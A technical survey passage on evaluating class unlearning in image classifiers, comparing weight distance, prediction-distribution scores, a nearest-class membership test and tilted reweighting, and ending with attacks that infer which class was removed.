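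A recovery test for a class therefore has to reintroduce the label, either with real images or, as in the audit by Dehghani and colleagues, with relabelled random vectors. They count a class as recovered if forget accuracy rises by at least a set amount while retain accuracy falls by no more than a second set amount. SCRUB's results also depended heavily on the task. It was among the easiest methods to reverse for single images, but came close to the retrained model in most tests of class unlearning.

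Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do test recovery of whole classes. Their score adds up how far the model's error on the forgotten data remains above its minimum during $K$ steps of relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big( E_t - E_{\min} \big)$$

Here $E_t$ is the error after $t$ steps and $E_{\min}$ is the lowest error that training can reach. A model that relearns quickly has a low score. Tran and Woo removed 30% or 50% of the Tiny-ImageNet classes from a ResNet and found high scores for methods that mix random noise into the weights at every step. This agrees with what Siddiqui and colleagues found for single images.

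Tran and Woo's main results support weight distance only indirectly, because they compare the relearning delay with accuracy, not distance. Damage to a model can also slow relearning. SalUn had a high score too, but after it removed 30% of the classes, the model's accuracy on the retained training images was only 56.9%, against 92.7% for a retrained model. In an image generator that relearned with the Adam optimiser, adding noise made recovery slightly faster.

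The UNSIR results are a small counterexample for whole classes, since AllCNN's weights moved only half as far as in retraining, yet it still needed more than 100 epochs to relearn airplanes. FRAG might explain such cases better, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on language models. It also requires examples of the forgotten material, which an operator under the zero-glance restriction no longer has. In a classifier's early layers, cars and trucks activate many of the same inputs, so the score would probably provide little information there.

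Neither Siddiqui and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested layer-wise distances as predictors, because both used a single distance for the whole network. A direct test would apply several unlearning methods to the same classifier, keep only the models with near-zero forget accuracy and good retain accuracy, and compare each layer's distance with relearn time. It would also need several training seeds and a model retrained without the class, to show how quickly a network learns the class for the first time.

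## How predictions on the forgotten class are measured, and what shapes them

Tarun and colleagues' second check, the prediction distribution, uses only the labels that the unlearned model gives to images of the forgotten class. Unlike weight distance, it can compare models with different architectures, which Goel and colleagues describe as an advantage of output comparisons in general.

### From images to a distribution

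The operator runs automobile images from outside the training set, such as the 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, through the unlearned model and counts how many receive each label. Andreou and colleagues also use held-out images when they remove a class, to test whether unlearning extends beyond the training images. A model that has only memorised wrong labels for its 5,000 training cars might still recognise new ones.

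The result is one row of a confusion matrix. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) defines the entry $C_{A,B}$ as the number of images of class $A$ that the model labels $B$. In the automobile row, the "automobile" entry gives forget accuracy, and the other nine entries give the prediction distribution. If the model still labels some cars correctly, dividing the nine counts by their own total keeps the two measurements separate.

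One can also average the softmax probabilities instead of counting labels. For $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with predicted labels $\hat{y}(x_i)$, the share of labels $h_k$ and the average probability $\bar{p}_k$ for class $k$ are

$$h_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = k], \qquad \bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_k(x_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

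Label counts and average probabilities can give very different impressions of the same model. If a model gives every car a probability of 0.12 for truck and 0.11 for each of the other eight retained classes, it labels all 1,000 cars as trucks. The label counts show a complete single-class collapse, but the average probabilities are almost even. Averages can also hide differences between models. A model that gives half the cars a probability of 1 for truck and the other half a probability of 1 for ship has the same averages as one that gives every car a probability of 0.5 for each.

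A stricter method compares the two models image by image. *Learning with Unlearning* computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' probabilities for each image, then averages the results. Andreou and colleagues' software can also report the share of images that get the same label from both models. Models with matching totals can still disagree on individual images. For example, each could label 850 of the 1,000 cars "truck", yet the two could agree on only 700 of the cars.

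### Scoring the distribution

The simplest score is the share of the commonest label, $\max_k h_k$. With nine retained classes, it ranges from 1/9 for an even spread to 1 for a complete collapse. Entropy takes all nine shares into account:

$$H(h) = -\sum_k h_k \ln h_k$$

It ranges from 0 for a complete collapse to $\ln 9$, or about 2.20 nats, for an even spread. Neither score requires a retrained model.

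With a retrained model, one can compare its distribution $r$ with the unlearned model's distribution $h$, using either total variation or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(h, r) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |h_k - r_k|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, r) = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{r_k}$$

Total variation is the smallest share of images that would need a new label to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is harder to use with label counts, because it is infinite if the unlearned model gives even one image a label that the retrained model never gives. Average softmax probabilities avoid this problem because they are never exactly zero.

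### How Tarun and colleagues read it

Tarun and colleagues treat a single repeated label for the forgotten class as a possible sign of exposure, and a random-looking spread of labels as proof of erasure. They also find it reassuring if the distribution of predictions is similar to a retrained model's.

Tarun and colleagues present their evidence in bar charts. They describe the predicted labels as randomly distributed over the retained classes, based on four charts of AllCNN and ResNet-18 predictions on CIFAR-10 after UNSIR removed one or two classes. They also call the prediction distributions of an unlearned and a retrained AllCNN very similar, based on two more charts that show them side by side. They give no numerical score for either claim.

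A score for randomness would have helped, because randomness is hard to judge by eye. If a model chose among nine labels at random for 1,000 images, each label would get about 111 images, with a standard deviation of about 10. A model whose chart had bars of 60 and 180 would clearly favour some classes over others, even though the chart might look scattered.

Tarun and colleagues also conclude that the unlearned model cannot confidently link the forgotten images to any one retained class, but label counts do not measure confidence. A model could assign 99% probability to every label it gives and still spread those labels evenly across the retained classes.

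An unlearned model can spread its predictions in a random-looking way and also resemble a retrained model only if the retrained model spreads its predictions too. If the retrained model labels most cars "truck", an unlearned model cannot meet both criteria.

### When the scores disagree

In an invented example, a retrained model labels 850 of 1,000 cars "truck" and divides the rest evenly among the other eight classes. Model A labels 900 cars "truck", and model C labels 900 "frog". Both divide the rest evenly among their other eight classes. Model B divides all the cars evenly among the nine classes. Some counts are fractional because of the even division.

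| Model | Truck | Frog | Each other class | Entropy (nats) | Total variation from retrained | KL from retrained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 850 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 900 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 111.1 | 111.1 | 111.1 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| C | 12.5 | 900 | 12.5 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 3.40 |

If high entropy is the goal, B is perfect and A looks suspicious, but A nearly matches the retrained model and B is far from it. The retrained model would also look suspicious by entropy, although it has never seen a labelled car. Entropy also cannot distinguish A from C, because it does not depend on which class the model assigns the images to.

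The example is realistic in that retrained models do tend to favour similar classes. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) reports this for automobiles and trucks. Low entropy is therefore not a warning sign in itself.

### Earlier and related measures

Goel and colleagues list two earlier measures that compare the outputs of unlearned and retrained models using the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Peste and colleagues applied it to the two models' confusion matrices, and Golatkar and colleagues to their softmax outputs. For a single row of shares, the L1 distance is twice the total variation. But a full CIFAR-10 matrix has ten rows, so a large discrepancy in the automobile row can be hard to distinguish from small differences in the other nine.

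Goel and colleagues' example of a randomised network is a problem for output comparisons as well as for weight distance. The network retains no information about the forgotten class, but its outputs still differ from a retrained model's, so a poor match does not prove that information remains.

Some work on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, treats evenly spread predictions on the forgotten class as the ideal. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) write in their survey *Federated Unlearning* that a model should ideally choose at random among the remaining classes when it sees an image from a removed one. They also describe a metric from the VeriFi system, the KL divergence between the model's output on forgotten data and a uniform distribution. A value near zero is meant to show that the model can no longer make meaningful predictions about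 that data.

Over nine retained classes, the divergence from uniform is $\ln 9 - H(h)$, so it gives the same information as the entropy. In the example, it is 0 for model B, 1.66 for model A and 1.46 for the retrained model. By this standard, the retrained model would be judged not to have forgotten the class, even though it was never trained on it.

Romandini and colleagues use the metric more carefully in their own experiment, in which one of 500 parties leaves halfway through training. They compare the model's divergence from uniform on that party's data with that of a model trained without the party, rather than with zero. When all parties had similar data, the model that had trained with the party kept making more meaningful predictions than the other model for the rest of training.

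The survey warns that a model that has unlearned a class might mistake that class for one other class. To check for this, it suggests a measure by Wang and colleagues that compares how accuracy is distributed over the classes in the unlearned and retrained models. As the survey describes it, the measure cannot detect the problem, because per-class accuracy does not show which wrong labels the forgotten-class images receive. Models A, B and C all have an automobile accuracy of zero, so they get the same score if they classify the retained images equally well.

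The prediction distribution is also a less established measure than weight distance. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a framework for comparing 23 unlearning methods, uses eleven metrics. These include the Euclidean distance to a retrained model's weights, but not the distribution of predictions on the forgotten class.

### How the unlearning method shapes the distribution

An unlearning method often determines the prediction distribution directly, through the outputs it trains the model to give. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, show this by splitting the training loss into two parts. Let $p$ be the target distribution for an image of forgotten class $f$, and $q$ the model's output. Then

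$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(b)} \,\|\, q^{(b)}\big) + (1 - p_f)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, \hat{q})$$

Here $p^{(b)}$ and $q^{(b)}$ contain only two probabilities, one for the forgotten class and one for all the others combined. The distributions $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{q}$ cover only the retained classes and are rescaled to sum to 1. The first term pushes the model to stop predicting the forgotten class, and the second determines which retained classes it predicts instead.

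Many methods train the model on the forgotten images with wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues show that this is the same as using a target with probability 1 on the wrong label and 0 on every other label. If every car is labeled "frog", the loss is lowest when the model is certain that every car is a frog, so training pushes the model toward single-class collapse.

Some methods instead choose the wrong label for each image with an adversarial attack, which alters the image slightly until the original model changes its prediction. The class easiest to reach by altering pixels need not be the one that looks most similar, so the attack may not label most cars as trucks.

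Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues provide some evidence about which classes the models assign to automobile images. For each ResNet-18 model, they trained a simple classifier to tell trucks from the other retained classes by the truck logit alone, then counted how many automobile test images this classifier classified as trucks. This count can differ from the number of automobiles that the ResNet-18 model itself labels as trucks, because an image can have a high truck logit and an even higher logit for another class.

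| Model | How it treats forgotten images | Automobiles accepted as trucks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Never trains on them | 90.10 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains only on retained images | 76.65 |
| Random labels | Trains on randomly chosen labels | 35.18 |
| Boundary unlearning | Shifts the decision boundary around the class | 21.53 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the error on the correct label | 17.14 |
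| SCRUB | Moves outputs away from the original model's | 9.74 |

One version of boundary unlearning relabels images with the nearest class found by an adversarial attack. Its low score suggests that methods based on nearby decision boundaries do not necessarily make the model classify cars as trucks.

Random labels push the model towards equal probabilities for the nine retained classes. If each image gets a new random label from these classes every time the model trains on it, its average loss is $-\frac{1}{9}\sum_k \ln q_k$, which is lowest when every $q_k$ is 1/9. In practice, the predictions may be less even. The network can memorise the labels if they stay fixed, and if the probabilities are nearly equal, a slight preference for one class can decide the predicted label of every image. The score of 35.18% is consistent with a weaker preference for truck than after retraining, but it does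 not show how the remaining cars were classified.

*WSS-CL* (2025) trains the model to give forgotten images equal probabilities for all classes. An even distribution therefore shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the features have lost the class. Random-label unlearning also pushes predictions towards an even spread, and Gao and colleagues' probes still found the class in the features afterwards. The equal probabilities in *WSS-CL* include the forgotten class, so about a tenth of the cars would still be labelled correctly if tiny differences decided the top label at random.

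Gradient ascent, which the UNSIR experiments call NegGrad, sets no destination for the images. If the logits of a single image could move freely, a step of size $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_f = -\eta\,(1 - p_f), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\, p_k \quad \text{for } k \ne f$$

Whichever retained class has the highest probability gains the most, so its lead over the other retained classes grows. In a real network, all images share the same weights, so one class could become the top prediction for nearly every image.

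The published results are consistent with this but do not prove it. When Tarun and colleagues used NegGrad to remove seven classes from ResNet-18, accuracy on the three retained classes fell to 31.87%. A model that gave every image the same retained label would score 33.33%, but a model that guessed at random would average the same. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' score of 17.14% shows that most cars did not have truck-like logits after gradient ascent. Some cars may still have been labelled "automobile", since the method left an average forget accuracy of 14.12% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

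Fine-tuning's predictions are much closer to the retrained model's than SCRUB's are, although Jeon and colleagues' information difference index ranked the two methods in the opposite order. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their own models, but it suggests that a model can predict like a retrained one and still hold much more information about the forgotten class.

### A plausible distribution from unchanged features

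The bias trick shows why this is possible. Suppose the operator subtracts $\beta$ from the automobile bias, as Zheng and colleagues do in BiasShift. The automobile logit falls by $\beta$ for every image, and the other logits stay the same. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability for class $y$ and $f$ is the forgotten class, the new probability for a retained class is

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(f \mid x) + e^{-\beta}\, p(f \mid x)}$$

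As $\beta$ grows, the last term in the denominator vanishes, which leaves

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(f \mid x)}$$

The shift does not affect the logits of the retained classes, so the ratios between their probabilities are the same for every value of $\beta$. The automobile probability is therefore divided among these classes in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

For example, suppose the original model gives a car a probability of 0.98 for automobile, 0.015 for truck, 0.003 for ship and 0.002 for the other seven classes together. After a large shift, the probabilities are 0.75 for truck, 0.15 for ship and 0.10 for the rest. The car gets the label "truck", which was the original model's second choice. For all the cars that the original model recognised, the new label counts are a tally of its second choices.

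These second choices can look reasonable because the original model learned which classes resemble automobiles. A network can therefore produce a plausible distribution of predictions even if its features are unchanged and still contain everything it learned about automobiles.

Zhou and colleagues train toward the same rescaled probabilities to preserve the original model's preferences among the retained classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues find that this does not reproduce retraining. In their plots for automobile and frog, the retrained models concentrate their predictions on a few similar classes more strongly than the rescaled probabilities do. Comparing predictions with those of a retrained model might therefore expose the bias trick, even when the distribution looks plausible on its own.

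Their own method, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), adjusts the target to increase this concentration. Let $\tilde{p}(y \mid x)$ be the rescaled probability and $s_y$ a score for how similar class $y$ is to the forgotten class, based on the weight vectors in the head. The new target is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\tilde{p}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda s_y}}{\sum_{j \ne f} \tilde{p}(j \mid x)\, e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

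The operator can move more probability to similar classes by raising a single setting, $\lambda$. Without the adjustment, 47.2% of the forgotten-class images passed the nearest-class test, and with $\lambda = 10$, 82.1% passed. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 increased this to 98.6% but reduced retain accuracy from about 94% to 78%.

A model can also nearly match a retrained model on this test when only a few of its layers have changed. A version of TREW that updates two randomly chosen layers and leaves the rest of the original model's weights unchanged scored 94.67% on average across the CIFAR-10 classes, against 95.27% for retrained models.

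An operator could even produce TREW's target without any training. Multiplying a probability by $e^{\lambda s_y}$ is the same as adding $\lambda s_y$ to the logit of class $y$, so changing the biases would be enough. Applied to every image, these changes would also push other vehicles and animals towards truck and lower retain accuracy. The operator could avoid that with code that applies the changes only when the original model's top label is "automobile". The predictions could then look much like a retrained model's, but the code would work only because the network still recognises cars.

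## What a model that never saw the class predicts for it

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles labels most automobiles as trucks. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram, 2025), later revised and retitled *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, shows this in a confusion matrix. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), includes the same research and describes a similar pattern in an unlearned model, which labels a small share of automobiles as ships.

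Tarun and colleagues treat a single repeated label as a possible sign of exposure. But a model that never saw automobiles also comes close to giving them all the same label, so an unlearned model that spread them evenly over the nine retained classes would stand out.

### Why cars become trucks

A standard classifier has no label for "none of these". The head of the retrained model divides the whole feature space into nine regions, one for each retained class, so it assigns every image of a car to one of those classes. The assignment depends on features that the network learned for separating the retained classes. To tell trucks from ships and airplanes, it probably learned to detect wheels, windows and roads, which also appear in photographs of cars. The original model also had to learn what distinguishes a car from a truck, because confusing them raised its error, but the retrained model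 was trained without cars and didn't need that distinction to reduce its error.

Wang and colleagues plotted the features of test images with t-SNE, a technique that reduces features to two dimensions and tends to keep similar images close together. In the retrained model, the cars mixed with the trucks. In a CIFAR-100 model retrained without beavers, the beavers mixed with the shrews. Unlearned models often looked different. SalUn left the cars in a fairly separate cluster, while L2UL, a method that limits changes to the weights and features during unlearning, scattered them over several parts of the plot.

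These plots can make two classes look more merged than they are. Gao and colleagues could still identify most forgotten-class images by applying a linear probe to a retrained model's features, so a network that places cars among trucks can still retain enough detail to separate them.

### The class membership inference test

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a test of whether an unlearned model treats the forgotten class as a retrained model would. For automobiles, it works as follows:

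1. Retrain one or more models without automobiles and find the label they most often give to cars. This is the nearest retained class, truck.
2. Run the test images of the nine retained classes through the unlearned model and record the truck logit for each. Mark the 1,000 trucks as members and the other 8,000 images as non-members.
3. Train a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate the two groups by the truck logit alone. With only one input, this amounts to choosing a cutoff $\tau$.
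4. Run the 1,000 automobile test images through the unlearned model and count how many the classifier accepts as trucks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a retrained model and compare the scores.

For $n$ forgotten-class images, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{\text{truck}}(x_i) > \tau\big]$$

Each model gets its own cutoff, so the scores are comparable even if one model's logits are generally larger than another's. The test's name is a little misleading, because "membership" here means being a truck, not being in the training set. All the images come from the test set.

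The earlier version of the paper uses the truck probability instead of the logit, which makes the test easier to pass with the bias trick. The trick doesn't change any truck logit, so the logit score stays the same as in the original model. But it raises a car's truck probability, perhaps by enough to pass the probability version of the test.

### How far unlearned models are from retraining

The table gives the percentage of forgotten-class images that the test accepts. The first two columns are for automobiles and trucks in ResNet-18. In the second column, the tested model learned from only half of the training set, and the tester used the other half to train a reference model. The third column averages over all ten CIFAR-10 classes in VGG-19, each paired with its nearest retained class.

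| Model | ResNet-18, automobile | ResNet-18, automobile, half the data | VGG-19, average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.10 | 83.1 | 94.10 |
| Tilted reweighting | 83.63 | 86.1 | 94.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.65 | 66.8 | 79.69 |
| Random labels | 35.18 | 26.1 | 52.11 |
| Boundary unlearning | 21.53 | 11.6 | 18.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.14 | 12.8 | 27.36 |
| SCRUB | 9.74 | 9.4 | 14.07 |
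| SalUn | 6.51 | 2.11 | 8.59 |

Methods that push the model's outputs on forgotten images away from the nearest retained class score far below retraining. In the VGG-19 experiments, SalUn and SCRUB both reach zero forget accuracy, and SalUn also does well on an ordinary membership-inference test, yet hardly any forgotten-class images pass as the nearest retained class. Fine-tuning does much better, probably because it never trains on the forgotten images and so doesn't push their outputs in any particular direction. Wang and colleagues designed their own method, tilted reweighting, with this pattern in mind.

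A second experiment, in the earlier version of the paper, also suggests that such models are easy to tell from retrained ones, though its sample was small. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker on the outputs of three unlearned and three retrained models, then tested whether it could identify which kind of model a new set of predictions came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 97.50% of the time for SalUn, 96.79% for random labels, 84.47% for gradient ascent and 72.57% for fine-tuning. It was right 68% of the time for the best version of the researchers' own method at that stage, so even those predictions could be distinguished from a retrained model's more often than by guessing.

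The scores on the truck test differ between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, lower scores were better, apparently because they gave the share of cars that the test rejected. If so, the test accepted about 80% of cars after boundary unlearning in that version, compared with 21.53% in the later one. The earlier version also describes two incompatible ways of choosing the members and non-members, so the later figures are probably more reliable.

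The aim is to match the retrained model's score, so a higher score is not always better, although several of the paper's tables mark it that way. An operator who trained the model to label every car "truck" could score close to 100%, about ten points above the retrained model. The test also does not measure how the model divides the remaining cars among the other eight classes.

### Tilted reweighting

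Tilted reweighting (TREW) multiplies the rescaled probability $\tilde{p}_y$ of each retained class by $e^{\lambda s_y}$, to favour classes similar to the forgotten one. The similarity scores $s_y$ come from the original model's classification head. Let $c_y$ be the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors for class $y$ and for the forgotten class $f$, after a step that keeps only the main directions in which the weight vectors vary. Then

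$$s_y = \frac{e^{5 c_y}}{\sum_{j \ne f} e^{5 c_j}}$$

For automobile, the three highest cosines were 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. These are so close that the default $\lambda = 10$ changes the probabilities only slightly. If the rescaled probabilities were all equal, the target for truck would rise from 0.11 to 0.15. A car image with a rescaled truck probability of 0.50 would get a truck target of about 0.59 if the other eight classes had equal weights.

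Even so, this small tilt greatly increased the share of cars that pass the truck test. Many cars may have been just below the test's cutoff, so that a small change was enough for them to pass. A large difference in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in the predictions.

The exponential form has a mathematical justification. Suppose we want a distribution $q$ over the retained classes whose average similarity, $\sum_y q_y s_y$, has a chosen value, but which otherwise departs as little as possible from the rescaled probabilities. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \tilde{p})$ under that constraint gives

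$$\ln \frac{q_y}{\tilde{p}_y} = \lambda s_y + \text{constant}$$

which is the tilted target. The value of $\lambda$ depends on the average similarity that we asked for.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a moderate error in $\lambda$ does no harm. For a given image, let $\lambda_t$ be the setting that brings the target closest to the retrained model's distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement over no tilt at that setting, and $v$ an upper limit on the variance of the similarity scores under the tilted distributions. If $\lambda_t$ is positive, then every setting in the range

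$$0 < \lambda \le \lambda_t + \sqrt{2\Delta / v}$$

gives a target at least as close to the retrained model as the untilted one. The condition means that the retrained model must favour similar classes more than the rescaled probabilities do, as the retrained models in the paper's plots did for automobile and frog. But an operator cannot calculate $\lambda_t$ without a retrained model.

Wang and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10$ as a compromise between retain accuracy and a high score on the truck test. For automobiles, $\lambda = 15$ was the better choice for matching retraining. It scored 87.8%, against 90.1% for the retrained model, and its retain accuracy was only half a point lower than with $\lambda = 10$.

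They also tried calculating similarity separately for each image, from the distance between its features and the average features of each class. A car that looked more like a ship could then have a target that leaned towards ship. Only 65.6% of cars passed the truck test with this method, compared with 82.1% when all cars shared the same similarity scores, even though separate targets seem closer to how a retrained model would treat individual images.

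### Comparing whole distributions

The truck test looks at one class, so the earlier version of the paper also proposed a measure that covers every class, which Wang and colleagues call unlearning total variation (UTV). It calculates the total variation distance between the unlearned and retrained models' probabilities for each forgotten image, then averages over the $n$ images:

$$\mathrm{UTV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}\big(p^{r}(\cdot \mid x_i),\, p^{u}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

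Here $p^r$ and $p^u$ are the retrained and unlearned models' probabilities. In principle, this measure is better than the truck test because it would detect both an overshoot and a wrong division of the remaining cars. It needs a baseline, since two models retrained with different seeds would not agree perfectly on every image.

The published values are hard to interpret. UTV was 0.0480 for gradient ascent, 0.0494 for SalUn and 0.0620 for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was the furthest of the three from retraining by this measure, but by far the closest by the truck test. The values also seem too small. The average truck probabilities of two models cannot differ by more than their UTV, so SalUn's average would have to be within 0.05 of the retrained model's. That is hard to reconcile with a test that accepts 90.10% of cars in one model and 6.51% in the other, even allowing for the difference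 between logits and probabilities.

### Why another retrained model seemed to spread its predictions

If Tarun and colleagues read their charts correctly, their retrained AllCNN spread its predictions over the retained classes, much as UNSIR did. That seems to contradict the results for automobiles.

The choice of class may explain much of the difference. When Tarun and colleagues removed a single class from CIFAR-10, they removed airplanes. Automobiles clearly look most like trucks, but airplanes resemble birds in some ways and ships in others, and all three often appear against a plain blue or grey background. A retrained model could reasonably divide airplanes among several labels.

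The averages for retrained ResNet-18 models suggest that some classes lack a dominant neighbour. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, their mean score on the nearest-class test was 95.27%, with a spread of 10.92. No score can exceed 100%, so if the spread is a standard deviation, at least one result must have been below about 73%, though the average does not show which class it came from. Wang and colleagues describe retrained models as assigning forgotten images to "a few" similar classes, which is a weaker claim than collapse to a single class.

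Training may also matter. Tarun and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, and their retrained AllCNN classified 85.90% of the retained images correctly. Wang and colleagues trained for 101 to 201 epochs, and their retrained ResNet-18 models averaged 94.83%. A less accurate model confuses the retained classes with one another more often, so it will probably also spread its predictions for the forgotten images more widely. The experiment with half the training data also suggests this, since the retrained model's score for automobiles fell from 90.10% to 83.1%.

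These results don't show which explanation is correct, because the two teams used different classes, networks and training settings. Tarun and colleagues also judged their charts by eye, and a retrained model that labeled half the airplanes as birds and a quarter as ships might look spread out next to a complete collapse. Retraining both networks without airplanes and again without automobiles, using short and long training runs, and comparing the label counts could settle the question.

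### When the neighbours are missing or numerous

In a dataset with many classes, a forgotten class may have several near neighbours. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny removed the willow tree class from a CIFAR-100 model and found that the unlearned model labelled 25% of the willows palm tree, 17% forest and 14% oak tree. The predictions were concentrated on plants and landscapes, but no label came close to a majority. These figures come from an unlearned model, and a model retrained without that class might divide the willows differently.

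Unlearning also affected the neighbours. Accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47%, while the next largest loss for any class was 7 points. This would barely show in average retain accuracy, since a 26-point loss in one of 99 classes lowers the average by about a quarter of a point.

The nearest retained class also depends on what else the operator removes. If the operator removes trucks along with automobiles, a retrained model has to classify automobiles as something else, perhaps ships. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, studied a related effect on a larger scale. They removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K and compared the features of the original and retrained models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), given here as a percentage.

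When Kim and colleagues chose the 100 classes at random, the similarity between the original and retrained models was 88%. They suggest that the remaining classes preserved much of the same knowledge. For example, ImageNet-1K includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a model that has never seen one breed still learns a lot about dogs from the others.

They then chose ImageNet classes that resembled those in another dataset, such as CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They averaged the original model's features for each class in both datasets and picked the ImageNet classes whose averages were closest to those of the other dataset. Removing these classes together took away many of the alternatives, and the retrained model's features became less similar to the original's, increasingly so as the number of removed classes rose to 300.

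Kim and colleagues measured features rather than the labels that the retrained models gave to forgotten images, but the same reasoning applies to labels. If only one bird species is removed, a retrained model can label that species' images as other birds, but if most birds are removed, it has to choose among much less similar classes. A prediction distribution that is normal for one request may therefore be abnormal for another, even when both include the same class.

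This complicates a result from Wang and colleagues, who used tilted reweighting to remove CIFAR-100 classes one after another. The average score on the nearest-class test fell from 96.29% for one class to 92.31% for five and 87.07% for ten. They attribute the fall to errors that build up with each removal, but it could also come from the choice of classes or the loss of close neighbours. Only models retrained without the classes in each of the three requests could separate these explanations.

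### The need for a retrained model

To identify the forgotten class's nearest neighbour and establish a normal score, an evaluator has to train at least one model without that class. Kim and colleagues report that retraining took 4,667 minutes (more than three days) in the ImageNet experiments, while a method called pseudo-labelling took 30 minutes.

The reference model does not have to learn from the same images as the tested model. Wang and colleagues trained it on the half of the training data that the tested model had not used, and the test still exposed most of the unlearning methods. An auditor without the original training set could therefore use public data if it covers the same classes. A small reference model might be enough to find the nearest class, but its score could be a poor guide to what a larger or more accurate model would do.

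### Matching predictions without clearing the features

Pseudo-labelling relabels each forgotten image with the class that the original model ranks highest among those not forgotten, then trains the model on those labels. If automobile were the only forgotten class, it would usually label a car as a truck. The bias trick gives the same labels.

Kim and colleagues used it to remove 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Forget accuracy on test images fell from 76.1% to 1.0%, and retain accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 75.6% for a retrained model. To examine the features, they gave each test image in three other datasets the majority label of the five training images with the most similar features. The table shows how often this label was correct.

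| Source of the features | Office-Home, % | CUB, % | DomainNet-126, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| Pseudo-labelled model | 80.3 | 43.3 | 84.0 |
| Retrained model | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 |

Training without the 100 classes made the features less useful on all three datasets, by 6.5 points on the bird photographs in CUB. Pseudo-labelling barely changed their usefulness. Like every other method that Kim and colleagues tested, it produced features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

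## Whether an outsider can tell which class was removed

Both checks were proposed as signs that an outsider could tell which class was removed. Later researchers have measured this risk more directly by trying to identify the missing class themselves, as an outsider would. In face recognition, this could mean identifying the person who asked to be removed.

An outsider may also want to know whether someone removed the class or the model never learned it. This is a separate question, because a model retrained without the class cannot recognise it either.

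### What the outsider holds

An outsider with photographs of every candidate class can identify the removed class from the model's predictions, with little need for an attack. If the model lists "automobile" among its labels but never gives that label to a car, the missing class is obvious, whether the model is unlearned or retrained. Finding the class without such photographs is harder, and the difficulty depends on whether the outsider has both versions of the model, only the unlearned weights, or only the unlearned model's answers.

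Early work assumed that the outsider had access to the model both before and after unlearning. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a customer of an online image-recognition service. Before the update, the customer alters random noise until the model assigns it to a chosen class with more than 99.9% confidence, and makes ten such images for each class. After the update, the customer submits the images again and looks for the class whose confidence has fallen most.

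On STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, this approach identified the right class in all ten cases after an approximate unlearning method, and in nine of ten after retraining. The experiment was not quite class unlearning, because Hu and colleagues removed only the private images of each class, about 50, and the network had already learned from a larger set of public images.

Operators usually delete the old model when they replace it, so later work has focused on outsiders who see only the new one. But deleting the old model would not stop a customer who had already prepared the test images.

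### Finding the class from the unlearned model alone

In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the removed class from the unlearned model alone. They used LeNet, a small network, on greyscale images of digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They attacked models produced by retraining, fine-tuning, random labels, gradient ascent and amnesiac unlearning, which records each training update and subtracts those from the forgotten data.

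The first group of attacks compares weights. The outsider freezes the unlearned model's feature layers and trains many new classification heads on small sets of images, some from retained classes and some from the forgotten one. Heads trained on retained classes tend to resemble the unlearned model's own head more closely, measured by the dot product of their weights or the difference between them.

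These attacks require images of the forgotten class, and an outsider who has those could run them through the model instead. Some versions also learn their decision rule from heads already labelled as retained or forgotten. The attacks show that the head contains a signal, but they are not a very realistic threat.

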